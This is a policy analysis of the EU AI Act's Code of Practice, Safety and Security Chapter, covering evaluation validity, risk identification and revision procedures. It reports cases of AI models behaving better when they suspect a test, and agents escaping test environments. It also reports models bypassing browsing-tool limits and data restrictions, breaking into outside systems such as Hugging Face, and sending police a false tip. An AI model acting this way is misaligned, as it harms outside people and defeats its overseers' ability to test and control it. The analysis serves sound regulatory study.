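The effect on results is harder to measure, but it exists. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3. The researchers then found that the models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognizing the test.

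These measurements are from 2025, and the problem has probably grown as models have become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. It warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

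Appendix 1.3 of the Code already lists a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" as a possible source of risk, and the glossary's definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and underperforms. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being watched but is not trying to evade oversight. Arguably it does, since such a model also leaves its testers with a false belief. Either way, the test would lack external validity, so the company would have to address the problem.

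Requiring companies to use "state of the art" methods helps less here than it does with elicitation, because even the best existing methods may not be good enough. A signatory can do everything Appendix 3.2 requires and still have a model that behaves well only in tests. The safety margin then has to cover the remaining uncertainty, but there is no published estimate of how wide a margin a 13% rate of voiced suspicion would justify.

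### Tests that reached real websites

Several evaluations in 2026 showed that making tests more realistic, the obvious remedy, can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits in their own browsing tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

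In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out form submissions, according to Anthropic's report as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

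The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had already had a more serious incident. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the internet access was meant to mirror the tools an attacker would have. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to do almost exactly that. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September.

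Suppose a signatory is ready to release a new model while its own internet access is still off. Customers will use the model with a web browser, so the expected context of use includes one. If the company simply leaves the browser out of its test, the test has the same defect as a cyber test without a command line, and the company has probably broken its commitment.

A company could build an imitation of the web, with copied sites and fake police forms. The Chapter seems to allow this, because it requires "equivalent" tool access and never mentions a live connection. The glossary also suggests that companies show external validity by documenting how a test environment differs from the real world, which implies that some difference is acceptable. But an imitation gives the model more chances to detect that it is being tested, and results from a poor imitation would be weak evidence of what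 happens on the open web.

The company could instead keep the live connection and watch it closely. AISI chose something like this, with tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect ones) that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects outsiders but makes the results somewhat less informative. A run stopped as the model breaks out may be the most alarming one, but it counts as a failure if the tester records only whether the model completed the task.

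Testing in either an imitation network or a live setting can satisfy Appendix 3.2, and the choice should depend on the risk. An imitation network is probably good enough for testing whether a model can break into a server, because the server behaves the same way in both settings. A convincing live setting matters more for testing whether a model respects limits when nobody seems to be checking.

The Chapter contains much less on the safety of the tests themselves. Signatories' general duty to keep risks acceptable during development as well as after release covers evaluations, but the specific provisions have other purposes. The sandboxes in Appendix 4.4 are meant to stop a model from copying itself out of the company, and the security measures in Appendix 3.4 protect the model from the people who test it. No provision sets out how a company should keep its evaluation from harming a police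 department, and a later definition of the state of the art in "model evaluation methods" would not obviously cover this.

Realistic tests can also go wrong by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. To test whether the models acted only because they believed the instructions, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. This is only one transcript, but it suggests that a model doesn't always become more careful when it recognises that a setting is real.

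### The Code's fixed numbers and named methods

Most of the Chapter's standards are relative, but a few details can be checked against this record. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, including the time to design, debug, run and analyse them. That is plenty for an existing automated test but short for a new one. Kelly and colleagues selected their questions in May and June 2026 and published in late November, and the laboratory work alone for the biology trial took most of a summer.

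Longer tasks will also use up more of the 20-day testing period. Vanschoren cites a measurement by METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Testers can run many copies at once, but they cannot shorten a single task that takes a week, and they need the first results before they can improve the set-up. The Code gives 20 days only as an example and says the time must suit the risk, the method and its novelty, so the AI Office can ask for more time without a revision. The more likely problem is that companies will treat 20 days as the norm because the Code gives no other figure.

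The minimum of five random samples per evaluation lets the AI Office see what a test looked like, but a sample that small often misses rare behaviour. Five runs drawn at random from AISI's 43 would have missed all nine bad ones about 29% of the time. If a behaviour occurs in one run out of a hundred, five samples would miss it about 95% of the time.

Measure 7.3 partly makes up for this. A company must also hand over any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks. Both requirements depend on someone knowing there is something to find. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for its incidents and missed a set that contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the wider search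 found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Automated review on that scale may already be part of the state of the art for evaluations with internet access. If so, Measure 3.2 requires signatories to do it, regardless of the number in the reporting rule.

"Light-weight benchmarks" help decide whether a model is close enough to a reference model for the company to skip some steps. Among other conditions, Appendix 2.2 requires the new model to score no higher than the reference model on them, within a negligible margin of error. This comparison works badly with tests that every model passes. In a selection of 12 models from three companies, Kelly and colleagues found scores between 98.5% and 100% when several tries counted, which would make all 12 look alike, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when they required consistency. A more capable new model could also score lower than the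 reference model if the company tested the reference model with an adapted set-up and the new one with a standard set-up.

The Chapter requires light-weight tests to be "at least state-of-the-art", which, read carefully, excludes a saturated test. It also requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors. The rule on reference models is weaker. Any model on the market before the Chapter's publication can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Better elicitation since then may have shown that some of those models are more capable than anyone thought in July 2025. In that case the grounds exist, but the company has to look for them, and the exemption gives it little reason to do so.

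The Chapter does not require a model to have a readable chain-of-thought, the text in which many models reason before they answer, but treats it as useful where it exists. Evaluators should have access to it as appropriate, the glossary lists legible and representative reasoning traces among the ways to show internal validity, and Measure 7.5 gives a less legible chain-of-thought as an example of what a company should tell the AI Office. These provisions would still apply if models reasoned differently, but the tests might no longer work. Anthropic's 13% and much of the evidence from Apollo Research and OpenAI come from reading what models wrote. If a later model stops writing down its suspicions, the measured rate will fall even if the model still has them, and a company could report the fall as progress.

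## How a newly recognised risk enters the assessment

Better tests help only with the risks that a company is looking for, so a new risk must first enter the assessment. Measure 2.1 brings risks into the assessment in two ways. Under the European Commission's published text, every signatory must assess the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, regardless of its model. It must also search for other systemic risks, and this search can identify a new one without any change to the text.

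The company first lists risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives the five types of harm in the legal definition as a starting point and adds examples that the company must draw on, including privacy, non-discrimination, economic security, democratic processes, the environment and the concentration of power.

The company then analyses each risk it has listed to decide which are systemic. Appendix 1.3 gives possible sources of risk, such as an ability to use tools, discriminatory bias or a large number of users, but its list is not exhaustive. Appendix 1.2 repeats the three conditions in the definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Other features, such as speed or irreversibility, strengthen the case but cannot replace those conditions.

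When searching for risks, a signatory must take account of research, incident records and what it knows about its own and similar models. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Public release of that information is enough to create this duty. If the AI Office published a paper on a new risk, every signatory would have to consider the paper in its next search but would not have to agree with it.

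Suppose researchers find that investment assistants built on the same advanced model tend to sell the same shares at the same time, which could set off a crash. Economic security is among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the company that developed the model could hardly leave this risk off its first list. But if assistants built on much weaker models behave the same way, the company can conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and drop it. That conclusion is harder to defend if investors trust only the most advanced models with large sums. The company also can't rely on such assistants having few users today, because recital (g) calls for extrapolating adoption rates and research trends when identifying risks.

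### What a place on the list changes

Once a company has found a risk to be systemic, it must do almost the same work whether or not the risk is on the Code's list of specified risks. Measure 4.1, however, requires measurable tiers for specified risks but allows different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

The larger difference between listed and unlisted risks comes earlier, when the company identifies which risks to assess. It must assess cyber offence, which is on the list, even if it then finds that its model poses little cyber risk. The later work on an unlisted risk happens only if the company itself identifies that risk. The company has an incentive not to, since every risk it identifies means more tests and another possible reason to delay a release.

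This finding is subject to some checks. Under Recital (i), signatories should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith when in doubt, considering the probability and severity of harm. Under Measure 10.1, they must record the key decisions in their risk assessment and explain them to the AI Office on request, which should include a decision to drop a risk. But outside evaluators test for the risks the signatory has identified, and nothing in Appendix 3.5 calls for them to look for risks it missed.

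In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and evaluation results. A risk missing from a provider's assessment would be harder to catch than a false result, because there would be no result to check.

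### How six risks became four

The independent experts who drafted the Code shortened the compulsory list over several versions.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
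| Automated AI research | Listed | Within loss of human oversight | Within loss of control | Within loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed | Optional | Example to consider |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) presented its list of systemic risks as one that would change with science and society, but left open which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed several criteria from the legal definition and added practical ones: whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a provider can assess it, and whether anyone has already shown how. A newly recognised risk would often do badly on the practical criteria, since international recognition and assessment methods take time to develop.

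The same draft suggested that the list might belong in AI Office guidelines instead, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. If the drafters had moved the list there, the Commission could have added a risk without changing the Code.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) removed the practical criteria, partly because they might change. This made it easier for new risks to enter through the open search, even though the compulsory list became shorter. The drafters wanted that list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better, namely the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates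 online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act.

The final text kept the four risks but strengthened the requirement to look for others. The March draft had offered its other risks for "potential consideration", but signatories must now draw on the examples when they compile their lists of risks. The drafters also added new examples, including public mental health and the concentration of power.

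### The dispute over fundamental rights

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objected to making the assessment of discrimination and privacy risks optional. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions both, and the legal definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights. CDT argued that the drafters had read the definition too narrowly. When hundreds of products rely on one model, an ordinary bias can affect millions of people, even if a weaker model has the same bias.

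The wording supports the drafters. The definition mentions reach only as one reason a risk's impact may be significant, and the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT's evidence on that condition helps its case more. It cites research finding that larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. This shows a bias can grow with scale. Under the final text, growth with capability counts in favour of treating a risk as systemic, but does not by itself make the risk specific to the most advanced models.

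CDT was more persuasive about the gaps in other laws. A product built on a general-purpose model may fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, and the product's maker usually can't redesign the underlying model. The DSA requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These gaps are a good reason to change the law, but the Code cannot widen the Act's definition to fill them.

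The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in the drafting, also warned that the March text was moving away from protecting fundamental rights, and complained about transparency.

The final text resolves one of CDT's objections. Under the March draft, only the listed risks needed tiers, so a company that chose to assess discrimination still had no equivalent of a red line for it. Now every risk that a company identifies needs tiers or other acceptance criteria. CDT's main worry remains, because a company can still decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk. OpenAI publishes no tiers even for harmful manipulation, which is on the list, so companies will probably do little voluntary work on unlisted risks.

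### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The Scientific Panel is well placed to notice a new risk early. The Commission appointed the Panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. As the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the Panel advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert". A simple majority of members can send an alert if the Panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.

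The alert must give the provider's contact point, the relevant facts and the Panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model, request measures from the provider or designate the model as one with systemic risk, but it does not have to do any of these. If at least a third of its members agree, the Panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse.

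An alert is better suited to reporting a dangerous model than a new kind of risk, because it concerns a particular model, goes to the AI Office rather than to signatories, and leaves Appendix 1.4 unchanged. A published opinion could have a wider effect, because Measure 2.1 requires all signatories to take account of relevant information that the Panel releases. On the most natural reading, the endorsement condition applies only to "other initiatives", so the AI Office would not have to endorse the opinion first.

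The Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor models in the year before its full powers began in August 2026, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). However, the Panel had no members for ten of those twelve months.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions no alert but does describe some advice. After a special meeting on 9 October, the Panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, it discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations and the four specified risks, and grouped "socio-technical risks" with manipulation. That phrase and an invitation to members to propose further topics leave some room for risks not on the list.

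### Automated AI research

The drafts treated automated AI research more narrowly each time. The November 2024 draft listed it as a separate risk because models that do AI research could greatly increase the pace of development. The December draft moved it under loss of human oversight but still mentioned acceleration. The final text no longer mentions pace, and includes a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as a way loss of control may emerge. Appendix 1.3 separately lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

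The current text clearly covers a model that rewrites its successor in ways its developers can't follow. It is less clear whether the text covers a model that helps a company build its next model in three months instead of nine while people approve every step, because those people can still direct the model and shut it down. The danger in this case is that testing and safeguards don't keep up, or that one company gets far ahead of everyone else.

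A signatory could identify this acceleration as a separate systemic risk. The acceleration would easily meet the condition about high-impact capabilities, since weak models can't do the work. The condition that the impact can spread across the value chain is harder to meet if the company uses the model only internally. A company that wanted to avoid the extra assessment could reasonably argue that the acceleration doesn't meet this condition.

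Adding automated research to Appendix 1.4 would end the argument and require measurable tiers, perhaps based on how much a model shortens a research project. Such a measure is feasible, since Google DeepMind already considers evidence of how far its models speed up its own work. Even now, Measure 7.1 requires a Model Report to describe how the company uses the model to develop other models. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office presented a review of technological developments, including the automation of AI research, to the Advisory Forum, a body that gives the Commission and member states technical expertise. If the AI Office published that review, signatories would have to consider its relevant findings in their next search.

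### Chatbots and mental health

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a lonely user's delusions for weeks, and the user becomes seriously ill. The closest specified risk is harmful manipulation, but its final definition requires the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Flattering whoever happens to be using the chatbot is not obviously strategic or targeted. The March 2025 wording was closer to this case because it covered distorting people's behaviour through long conversations so that they made harmful decisions, if the harm was likely to be significant and large-scale.

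Mental health has a firmer place in the open search because Appendix 1.1 lists "public mental health" as an example, so every signatory must consider it. Measure 3.1 also suggests surveys and interviews about how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. The company can again question whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It could point out that much weaker chatbots also flatter their users. A critic could reply that only advanced models remember enough and sound convincing enough to hold a person's trust for months. Neither argument is obviously wrong, so the company's judgement is likely to prevail unless the AI Office challenges it.

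Incident reporting does not depend on that judgement. If a signatory establishes, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to serious harm to someone's mental health, it must normally report this within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. For a death, it has 10 days. Measure 2.1 requires the signatory to consider these incidents when it compiles its list of risks. A growing number of reports would make it harder for the signatory to argue that the risk is too small to assess.

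Putting this risk on the compulsory list would guarantee a full assessment, but the Chapter's tiers would fit it badly. The tiers must be defined by capabilities, although they may also include a model's tendencies. A company could make a chatbot more harmful by training it to be more agreeable, without making it more capable. For an unlisted risk, the company could use other criteria, such as the rate of harmful replies in long conversations, but for a listed risk it could use that rate only to supplement capability tiers.

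The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now covers part of the problem. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported in August that the DSA's stricter rules would extend to ChatGPT. A smaller companion app built on the same model could still fall below the user threshold for those rules. In November, the Advisory Forum discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its advice.

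### Agents that attacked outside systems

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed the first three of four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies told the Commission before the public, according to a news report carried by Euronext. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) noted that the Hugging Face attack came only days before the Commission gained its powers over such models.

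Loss of control is the best fit among the specified risks. The "or" in its definition ("reliably direct, modify, or shut down") means that failing to direct a model reliably is enough. Appendix 1.3 also lists "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard to legal duties, as a possible source of risk. Cyber offence fits less well because its definition is about enabling attacks and mainly describes help for malicious actors, whereas nobody at the companies in these incidents wanted to attack the victims. The Commission calls the incidents "loss-of-control incidents" in its news item on the Scientific Panel, which is not formal guidance but suggests how the AI Office reads the term.

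The Chapter also requires a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach, normally within five days of learning that its model was involved. Under Measure 1.3, an incident can also require other companies to act. A signatory has grounds to reassess its Framework if a serious incident involving a similar model suggests that its own risks may be unacceptable. For example, Google could not dismiss the Hugging Face attack merely because the agent belonged to OpenAI.

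Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent the two companies requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that article, the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk noted.

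By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents at all. It may not apply because the attacks happened during the companies' own tests, and the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market. However, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. The Chapter is clearer still for signatories, who accept that they should assess risks throughout development, including before release.

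A separate entry for attacks by AI agents would therefore add little to the duty to assess them, and would mainly affect the tiers. Without one, a company could base its loss-of-control tiers on whether a model can copy itself to another server, and so overlook a model that breaks into a stranger's system to finish a test. But Measure 2.2 already requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, and after the events of 2026 a company would struggle to defend a set of loss-of-control scenarios that left out such a break-in.

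### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public.

A model's ability to find flaws in encryption methods falls under the definition of cyber offence if it could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The definition gives "automated vulnerability discovery" as an example, and a flaw in an encryption method is a vulnerability in every product that relies on it. The definition fits less well when someone records encrypted messages and reads them later, because that person may never break into a computer. Even then, a company would have a poor case for declining to treat the risk as systemic, because the examples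 in Appendix 1.1 include risks to privacy, economic security and critical infrastructure, and weaker models presumably could not have found the flaws.

Ordinary cyber tests may still miss the ability. A model that finds few flaws in a set of small programs could be placed in a low cyber tier yet be exceptionally good at the mathematics behind encryption. Measure 3.2 partly guards against this by requiring open-ended testing, which aims to reveal unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities. Measure 3.1 suggests that companies also study what other models on the market can do. The announcement gives every signatory a reason to test its own models for the same skill, but a rival without the methods would have to design the test largely from scratch.

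A new entry in Appendix 1.4 would force each company to define a tier for breaking cryptography. Adding the skill to the examples under cyber offence would be simpler and would probably have much the same effect on testing. Unusually, the danger in this case no longer depends on access to the model, and neither change would deal with that. Measure 4.2 lets a company respond to an unacceptable risk by withholding the model, but anyone who learned of the weaknesses could exploit them without it. The Chapter also sets no specific deadline for telling the AI Office about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. The Model Report is due only around the time of release, and the deadlines in Measure 9.3 apply only after a serious incident.

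## Formal review and revision of the text

Adding an entry to Appendix 1.4 or setting a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities in unreleased models requires changing the Code's text. No single body can do this alone. The AI Office can have a new text drafted, but a company takes on new commitments only by signing them, and it can use them to demonstrate compliance only once the Commission has judged them adequate. The Chapter's commitments and measures contain no procedure for revising it. The only procedure comes from Article 56 of the AI Act and a few sentences on the Commission's website.

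Revision matters most for the parts of the Chapter that do not change as the science advances. These include the list of four specified risks, the minimum of five random samples per evaluation, and the exemption that lets a company skip the six-monthly update for an unchanged model. Companies could still use this exemption even if all researchers in the field agreed that it was a mistake.

### Article 56 after the 2026 amendments

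Article 56(8) of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the "review and adaptation" of codes of practice, particularly as technical standards emerge. The Office must do this "as appropriate", which lets it decide the timing. The paragraph sets no review interval and doesn't specify who should write the new text.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the 2025 Code, but Article 56 does not require this. It lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, and lists independent experts only among those who may support the process. For a revision, the Office could bring back the same experts, appoint new ones or ask providers for a draft. It could perhaps write the draft itself, although the Article's phrase "encourage and facilitate" suggests that someone else does the writing. The Office could also consult the Scientific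 Panel during drafting, according to Recital 116 in the Act's preamble (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The Panel had no members when the first code was drafted, so a revision would be its first chance to contribute.

Under paragraph 6, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and must publish the result. Until July 2026, the AI Office and the AI Board shared that assessment. The Commission now makes it "taking utmost account" of the opinion of the Board, which represents the member states, but can depart from that opinion.

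This assessment is mainly about coverage, so a code that deals with every duty in Article 55 could pass even if its list of risks was out of date. The paragraph that requires this assessment also requires the Commission and the Board to regularly evaluate whether the companies are achieving the code's objectives, and that evaluation is more likely to show that the text is out of date. The objectives, reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025), include ensuring that providers comply with the Act and enabling the AI Office to check that they do.

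Article 56 suggests measuring progress with key performance indicators where appropriate, but the Code has none. The chairs dropped them in March 2025, and the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. An evaluation will therefore have to draw on Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports. Officials can easily count how many reports arrived on time, but to judge whether the tests in them were sound, they would have to read the reports closely and compare companies that used different methods.

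### The power to approve a code, and the power to replace one

The July 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. According to Recital 41 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect.

Removing this power makes revision easier in one respect. If the Commission had approved the 2025 text by implementing act, it would presumably have needed another act, and another vote by the member states, for each new version. But the Commission has also lost a possible way to extend a revised text to companies that refuse to sign it.

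The Commission may still have a stronger power, under Article 56(9), to adopt its own "common rules" for meeting the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. These rules would apply to every provider, whether or not it had signed the Code. The Commission may use this power only if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The first condition can no longer be met, because the Code came out in July 2025.

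It is unclear whether the second condition can still be met. A company could argue that the whole paragraph was a safeguard for the launch and lapsed once the Commission and the Board had found the Code adequate. The power probably survives, because the date is attached only to the first condition and paragraph 6 provides for regular evaluation, which could lead to a different conclusion about the same text a few years later. Legislators did not settle the point when they rewrote paragraph 6, because they left paragraph 9 unchanged.

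Even on that reading, the power is a clumsy way to update a list of risks. The Commission would first have to declare that a Code it had endorsed was inadequate, which would take away the signatories' main means of showing compliance. It would then have to get its own rules through a committee of member states. The threat of common rules may be more useful than the rules themselves, since it gives companies a reason to accept a sensible revision.

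### If a harmonised standard takes over

Under the Act, the Code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists. Once the standards bodies had written one and the Commission had accepted it, the Commission would publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that followed the standard would then get a presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not give them.

The Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models as of the European Parliament's October 2026 timeline. Experience with high-risk AI systems, where work on standards started much earlier, suggests that the steps after a request would be slow. Delays to those standards were among the reasons the European Union gave for postponing most high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028. Standards bodies also work by consensus, whereas the experts who wrote the Code could keep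 a measure that some companies disliked.

A standard might cover only part of the Code, such as cyber evaluations. Read literally, Article 55(2) would end reliance on the Code for everything, including loss of control, as soon as that standard was published. This would make little sense, and the article limits the presumption of conformity to the obligations that a standard covers. A standard should likewise replace the Code only for those obligations, so that companies could keep using the Code for the rest, but the Act does not state this explicitly.

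In recital (d) of the Chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's signatories recognise that they may be able to rely on international standards that cover the Chapter's provisions. If an international body published such a standard for documenting evaluations, a signatory could use it without waiting for a revision of the Code, but would not gain a presumption of conformity.

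If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" instead, which also carry a presumption of conformity. But the Commission must first have requested a standard, so it cannot do this yet.

A harmonised standard would give companies more legal certainty, but it too would need revision as testing methods improved.

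### The promise of a review every two years

Before the Code was finished, *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a post on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, reported that the AI Office would review the systemic-risk part every two years and make any necessary adaptations.

In a set of questions and answers about the final text, the European Commission says, "The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years". It adds that the Office may propose a streamlined process and may facilitate formal updates in response to new technology, changes in the risks or experience with applying the Act. It also accepts that the Code will need periodic updates however carefully the chairs wrote it.

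The AI Office has promised to review the Code but has not promised to change it. It could examine the text in 2027, conclude that the words "state of the art" already keep the requirements current, and leave the text unchanged.

The promise of a review every two years has little legal force. The European Commission links it to Article 56(8), but the two-year interval does not appear in that article or in the Chapter's commitments and measures. EU courts do hold the Commission to some of the rules of practice it publishes. In Dansk Rørindustri, a 2005 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not depart from such rules in an individual case without good reasons. However, those rules covered how the Commission set fines for particular companies, while a promise to review a document does not determine how any individual case is decided. A company or campaign group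 that sued to force a review would very probably fail.

The promise also sets no start date for the two years. They end on 10 July 2027 if counted from publication, or on 1 August 2027 if counted from the adequacy assessment. It is unclear whether the Office must finish its review by then or only start it. The European Commission last updated the page on 20 July 2026 and announced no review there.

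### What the drafters asked for

The chairs had wanted something more definite. Their March 2025 draft included an appendix addressed to the AI Office, and techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, described it as recommendations on reviewing and updating the Code. The final Chapter understandably has no such appendix, since companies can't sign up to recommendations meant for a regulator, but its absence left updating to the Commission.

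In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Safety and Security Chapter again asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code, at least for their chapter. They made the request in the statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text. The Commission took up some of their proposals.

| The chairs' proposal | The Commission's published position |
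|---|---|
| An updating mechanism, presented together with the Code | A short answer in the Q&A; a streamlined process may follow |
| Regular reviews and updates, such as every two years | A review at least every two years; updates are optional |
| Input from stakeholders, including independent experts, in a process that can be lighter than the first | No statement on who will take part |
| Emergency updates in very rare cases, which could take effect immediately | No mention |
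| Continuing guidance on new developments | The AI Office may issue guidance |

The chairs wanted a regular schedule because it would be predictable. A company that knows which month a new text is due can plan its evaluations and budgets around it. Planning is harder under the Commission's version, because companies know roughly when the AI Office will review the Code but not whether it will propose changes or how long those would take. *From Code to Compliance*, an analysis by the European technology policy think tank interface, lists creating updating mechanisms among the tasks on which the Code's success depends.

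### How long a revision would take

If the AI Office wants a new text by 10 July 2027 and needs the nine months the chairs had, it would need to start by about 10 October 2026. If it starts in July 2027, the new text will arrive in April 2028, when the original wording will have been in use for 33 months.

Frontier models change much faster than that. In July 2025, the chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had reached Claude Fable 5.2. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to perfect in less time than it took to draft the Code.

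A revision would probably take less than nine months. The first drafters had to write three chapters from scratch, in a process that the European Commission says involved more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Adding one risk to Appendix 1.4 would be a much smaller job. If the AI Office allowed four weeks for a draft, six for comments, four for changes and three for the adequacy assessment, it would finish in about four months.

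A revision may also be slow, because it has no deadline and companies that prefer the current text have no reason to hurry. The first drafters had a legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and missed it by almost ten weeks, even though the obligations were due to take effect in August.

Companies would then need time to adjust. In the first year, before the Commission could impose fines, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. It has not said whether signatories of a revised Code would get a similar period. A company might need several months to define and test a new tier for automated AI research, so without a transition period, even careful companies could be in breach on the day they signed.

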